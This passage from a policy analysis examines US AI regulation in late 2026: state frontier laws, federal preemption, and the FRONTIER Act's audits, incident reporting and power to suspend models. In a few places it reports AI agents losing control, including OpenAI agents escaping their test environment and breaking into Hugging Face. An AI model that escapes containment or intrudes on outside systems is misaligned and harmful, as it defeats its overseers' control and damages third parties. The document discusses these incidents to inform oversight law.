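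Anthropic had a serious reason for the change, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to drop it. Anthropic could make the change without anyone's consent, whereas weakening a statute takes a public vote or at least an official decision that others can challenge.

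SB 53 closes only part of this gap. A large developer has to follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore remove a similar pledge from a framework that the law covers. To make such a pledge last, legislators would have to write the condition for pausing into the statute.

### Signs that a law is holding

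Patashnik and Weaver give analysts a checklist of risk factors and warning signs for policies in general. The table applies the idea to AI laws.

| Sign | The law is holding if | Someone is hollowing it out if | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | Officials learn of serious incidents from them | Serious incidents fall outside the definition | California's definition missed the July break-in |
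| Staff hired | The office fills technical posts and has steady funding | Posts stay empty | New York has made its first full-time hire |
| Deadlines kept | Duties begin on the planned date | Legislators postpone duties before they start | New York and Illinois start in January; Colorado and the EU postponed other AI duties |
| Penalties used | Officials investigate and correct violations | Known violations bring no response | California has sued OpenAI, under older laws |
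| Exemptions added | They are narrow and fix a specific problem | They release the companies that pose the most risk | New York narrowed its law before it began |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A year without fines could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked, and a later deadline may be sensible if an agency has not finished its guidance. Comparing official figures with other evidence helps. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the state's first summary of incident reports shows none for 2026, legislators will know that the definition of an incident is too narrow to cover the failures they most need to see. They could fix it by deleting the requirement that someone be hurt.

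## A worked case: trading state powers for a federal law

Since 2025, AI companies and their allies have pressed Congress to override state AI laws all at once, which would spare companies from fighting each one separately. By late 2026, the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, offered companies a version of this override in exchange for audits, incident reporting and a federal power to stop dangerous models. The bill's Democratic sponsor withdrew much of that offer after her party won the November elections.

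### Why companies value preemption

A large developer has more to fear from one state passing a much stricter law than the others than from the cost of complying with many different laws, though companies usually complain about the cost.

Suppose ten more states pass frontier laws, and each law costs a developer $2 million a year in extra filings and legal advice, or $20 million in total. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each year that a large state requires approval before release and delays the developer's next model by three months. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that delay would cost $1.25 billion, as calculated earlier, so the risk of delay would cost an average of $62.5 million a year. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the risk would cost only about $625,000 a year, but the filings and legal advice would still cost $20 million.

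The smaller company would be satisfied if every state accepted the same form, but the larger one wants protection in case a state passes strict rules, which only federal preemption can provide.

The value of that insurance depends on how long it lasts. At a yearly discount rate of 10 percent, three years of preemption is worth about a quarter as much as permanent preemption:

1 − 1/1.1³ ≈ 0.25

The sponsors of a federal law can therefore trade preemption for duties that companies would otherwise resist. They should ask for a lot, because preemption is hard to take back. If the federal law proved too weak, states could not act until Congress changed it, which would take 60 votes in the Senate.

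### Preemption with nothing in return

The first attempt to block state AI laws offered opponents nothing in return. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on these laws, enforced by withholding federal money from states that kept regulating. Its supporters put it in a budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the moratorium. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) credits the amendment to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee.

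Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, explained the problem in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He did not oppose preemption and thought a patchwork of state laws inefficient, but said state rules "can't simply be replaced with nothing." Members like him preferred keeping the state laws to accepting the deal on offer.

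President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework it published on 20 March 2026. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

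Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected each time that the administration had no power to cancel state laws. An executive order can make state regulation more expensive by threatening lawsuits and withholding money, but companies still needed Congress because only a statute could give them lasting protection.

### The June draft sets a price

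On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law two days earlier, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They would have risked fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits, the transparency duties and the broadest limits on states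 would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Most of the draft's frontier duties closely followed the laws of California and New York and the bill then awaiting signature in Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft greatly expanded Illinois's audits and protected the auditors from lawsuits.

The draft would also have overridden state laws that had little to do with the frontier safety risks the audits covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists two from California. One was AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries that xAI is challenging in court. The other was the part of SB 942 that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, which the draft would have replaced with voluntary standards.

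The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court against state measures. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

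Obernolte and Trahan responded by dividing the package. As one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

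Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to the official history reproduced in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring dates the introduction to June, the month of the earlier draft. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 training operations but adds duties as a company's revenue and spending rise. The table is based on the bill's text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

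| Tier | Size test, over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
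| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside body assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The spending test partly satisfies Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the law should be based on companies as well as models. It would also cover developers that spend heavily on training but earn relatively little, which New York's final law exempts from its main fines.

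### Two kinds of audit

In the yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois's, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. For the largest developers, the bill adds an assessment of whether the framework and other safeguards are good enough. This answers Scott Wisor's complaint that a company with a dangerous model could pass the Illinois audit.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

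In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving technical methods to these assessors instead of writing them into law, because methods will change. But weighing a new medicine against a small chance of mass death is partly a moral choice, and two competent assessors could disagree about it. Governor Hochul criticised New York's ban on unsafe releases as too vague, and a developer could say the same of this test.

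The assessors' incentives are also mixed. Developers hire their own assessors, which could reward leniency. However, the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. Injured people could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Fathom, which says it developed the assessor model, supported the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

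### Incidents without injuries

The federal bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill's definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. It includes any loss of control over a model by its developer, while California's includes loss of control only if someone is hurt. The federal definition also includes any theft of a frontier model's weights.

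Less than two weeks before the bill was introduced, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. In a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". California's law did not require OpenAI to report the escape, but the bill very probably would have if the model was above the threshold.

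The fines are also heavier than the states'. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### A power to stop a model, with limits

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. No state has enacted a comparable power.

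The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. A company that broke an order could face fines of $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

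If a new model would add 10 percent to the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year, a 45-day order suspending the model would cost the company about $620 million in revenue. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims.

Companies would benefit in exchange, because the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, its letter gave no details of the government's concern. Under the bill, an order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting it.

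The protection is incomplete, because an official could still use export-control law by claiming a different or lesser danger. But the clause does limit the president's discretion, and the president would have to sign the bill. The sponsors could therefore lose Trump's support by including a provision that wins over developers.

### What the states would give up

Section 9(b) sets the ceiling on state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. The section would probably leave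 intact California's suit against OpenAI under state unfair competition and nuisance laws, and the training-data law that the June draft would have overridden.

The introduced bill is much narrower than the June draft, but it would preempt state laws permanently instead of for three years. At the Washington panel on 1 December, Utah's Doug Fiefia objected even to the three-year version, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith. By the earlier calculation, permanent preemption is worth about four times as much to a company as a three-year version with the same scope.

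Another problem, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned about, is that preemption would start immediately while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its reporting duty, but the Commerce Department would have until late December to open a federal reporting channel. Developers would not need a federal safety framework until July 2028, and assessments of whether those frameworks were adequate might not begin until the end of 2028 or later.

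The ban on state rules also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 bars state rules for developers of any AI model. A state could not require a safety framework for a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal law would not require one either. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so this gap would grow as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

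States would probably lose the power to license models too. The section on audits covers any requirement that a developer obtain "approval" before release, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the section would also cover a direct ban on unsafe releases, like the one New York removed. Such a ban would require no outside assessment, but a court could read the section broadly enough to include it. The bill also doesn't explain what makes an obligation "new". The sponsors evidently meant to include existing laws, but a state could argue that the bill doesn't cover them.

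The worst outcome for the public would be for the federal duties to disappear while the preemption of state law remained. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis of the bill, points out that nothing makes one depend on the other. It gives the example of a court striking down the transparency duties and leaving the preemption in force permanently, and says one sentence could prevent this.

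State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers themselves. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state cases would stop until the federal case ended. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and drag it out. This may be unlikely, but states would give up power to a federal government whose willingness to use it changes with each election.

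### The outline that turned a ceiling into a floor

On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override only state laws less protective than it. According to Politico, as relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting and add new disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

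The timing suggests that the election improved Trahan's fallback. Before it, she needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House, and she had to accept a ceiling as part of the deal. Once her party had won the House, she could wait until January and introduce a stronger bill. The break-ins and the developers' calls for federal rules had also strengthened her position, so the election may not be the whole explanation.

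A federal floor requires a rule for deciding which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and usually requires a report only if there was an injury, so its reporting duty is clearly weaker than the introduced bill's. Illinois's duty to update employees monthly on concerns they have raised has no federal equivalent, so it should remain in force. The comparison would be harder if a state allowed five days to report, longer than the federal deadline, but also covered near misses that the federal law didn't. A company would argue that the state law was weaker because of its deadline, while the state would argue that it was stronger because it covered more incidents.

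A simpler rule would let states add duties but require them to accept a federal report that covers the same event. New York already accepts equivalent federal incident reports. The rule would remove duplicate paperwork with almost no loss of safety, and it would show which companies mainly objected to paperwork.

### Who wants what, and why

Developers no longer share one position. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI asked in September for mandatory national rules without saying whether they should override stricter state ones. The investors behind Leading the Future want light national rules that replace state laws. A developer that accepts a federal minimum gives up protection from stricter state laws. That is a disadvantage for Anthropic, but a smaller one than for a company that expects to struggle with strict rules.

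Trade groups make the broadest case for one standard. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Only a few were frontier safety laws, so the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of them in place.

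CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that he wanted a consistent national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. He also said legislators must define what an audit measures, and suggested building on international standards. A sponsor could act on this by writing a standard into the bill and asking whether CCIA would then support it. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July.

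Many state legislators want to respond to new harms without waiting for Congress, but their position leaves some room for a deal. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The FRONTIER Act divides powers in a similar way. But Fiefia also plans to bring back his own frontier bill in Utah, and the ceiling would void that bill's central duties.

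Unions fear losing state protections for workers. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labour federation, said of the June draft that any attempt to "tie the hands of states" was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The July bill would still let states regulate employers that use AI, so it may protect more of what unions care about than the draft did. A clause expressly preserving labour law would make that protection harder to dispute.

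Advocacy groups disagree about whether the July changes were enough. Public Knowledge criticised the draft but later supported the bill. In a release published by Capitol Releases, Trahan credited that change to revisions her office had made with the group. ARI's president, Brad Carson, who also co-leads the Public First network, welcomed some revisions but objected to permanent preemption. EPIC's Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, he would let courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way.

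The House sponsors from both parties liked having one set of rules. Houchin warned in June that fifty different laws could help China overtake the United States. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill's uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's rewrite could therefore lose some Democratic co-sponsors as well as Republicans, though none had publicly said so.

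### The votes in the new Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the parts of the package might reach the House floor together in December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 with the other unfinished bills if Congress has not passed it.

By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The table assumes that every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes.

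| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | At least 259 of 435 | 56 of 100 |
| Votes to pass, or to end debate in the Senate | 218 | 60 |
| Republicans needed | None | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

A floor could pass the House without any Republican votes, but a ceiling that most Democrats opposed would be much harder to pass. Even with every Republican vote, it would need 16 Democratic senators, up to 45 Democratic representatives, and a Democratic Speaker willing to schedule the vote.

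The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 shows that nearly every Republican senator would reject preemption that offered nothing in return, but not that four of them would vote for audits. Josh Hawley, who has sponsored bills on testing AI models and on liability for hacking by AI agents, seems the most likely to support audits. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but they had signed on to the ceiling version. Overriding a veto could also take the votes of 31 House Republicans.

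Nobody on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement, while Butler hoped for progress but did not expect the president to sign a bill in that time.

### Three possible deals

The entries in this table are judgements based on the positions and votes above.

| Deal | Who gains most | Who could block it | What might move them |
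|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with audits | Large developers, which get one set of rules; people in states with no frontier law | House Democratic leaders; Senate Democrats | An expiry date for preemption; no preemption before the federal duties start |
| Floor with audits | The public; states that want to go further; developers that already meet high standards | President Trump; 41 senators | One report accepted by every state; developers' support; a place in a bill that must pass |
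| Floor with licensing | The public, if pre-release checks work; developers confident of approval | The president, most Senate Republicans and many developers | Another serious incident; a narrower power to stop particular models |

A ceiling with audits would give the public more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Most states have no frontier law, and no state law covers a loss of control that causes no injury or lets an official stop a model. Earlier negotiations suggested that sponsors should be reluctant to give up the legal basis for stopping a release, and this bill would create one nationally. Democrats could accept a ceiling if each limit on the states took effect only when the matching federal duty did, and if the ceiling expired after three years, or sooner if a court struck down the duties. These terms would take little from a company that wanted only a consistent standard,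 so a company that refused them would probably be seeking relief from regulation.

Trump is the main obstacle to a federal floor with audits, because it would not give him the national limit on state laws that he has sought by executive order and through Congress. But six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord, which he called "morally binding", so he would struggle to call audits an intolerable burden. Public support from those companies could also win over Republican senators. Sponsors could add the text to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, although the moratorium's supporters tried this in 2025 and failed.

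Licensing would face the same president and more company opposition. Amodei supports letting the government block dangerous models, but that is unlikely to persuade most other developers. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act looks like the strongest power to block models that could pass this Congress. It lets developers release a model unless an official intervenes, so slow reviews would not delay every launch. Sponsors who want licensing could accept this power and ask for a required vote on stricter rules after the first few years of reports.

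The choice between these deals depends heavily on what states would do if Congress did nothing. Suppose existing and future state laws would bring the public a benefit of 20. A ceiling with audits would replace them with a federal law that has a benefit of 50, for a gain of 30. A floor with audits would let states go further and bring the total benefit to 70, for a gain of 50. If the floor has a 20 percent chance of passing, its expected gain is 10, and the ceiling would need about a 33 percent chance to match that.

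If states look likely to pass stronger laws, worth 35 instead of 20, a ceiling would add only 15. It would then need a 67 percent chance of passing to match a floor that still added 50. These values are invented, but they explain why strong state bills make safety advocates less willing to accept a ceiling.

The same bills make companies willing to concede more for a federal ceiling on state AI laws. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships, so developers have more reason to fear a strict state law than they did in June. The most that companies would concede and the least that advocates would accept have therefore both risen. A deal is possible only while companies would concede more than that minimum.
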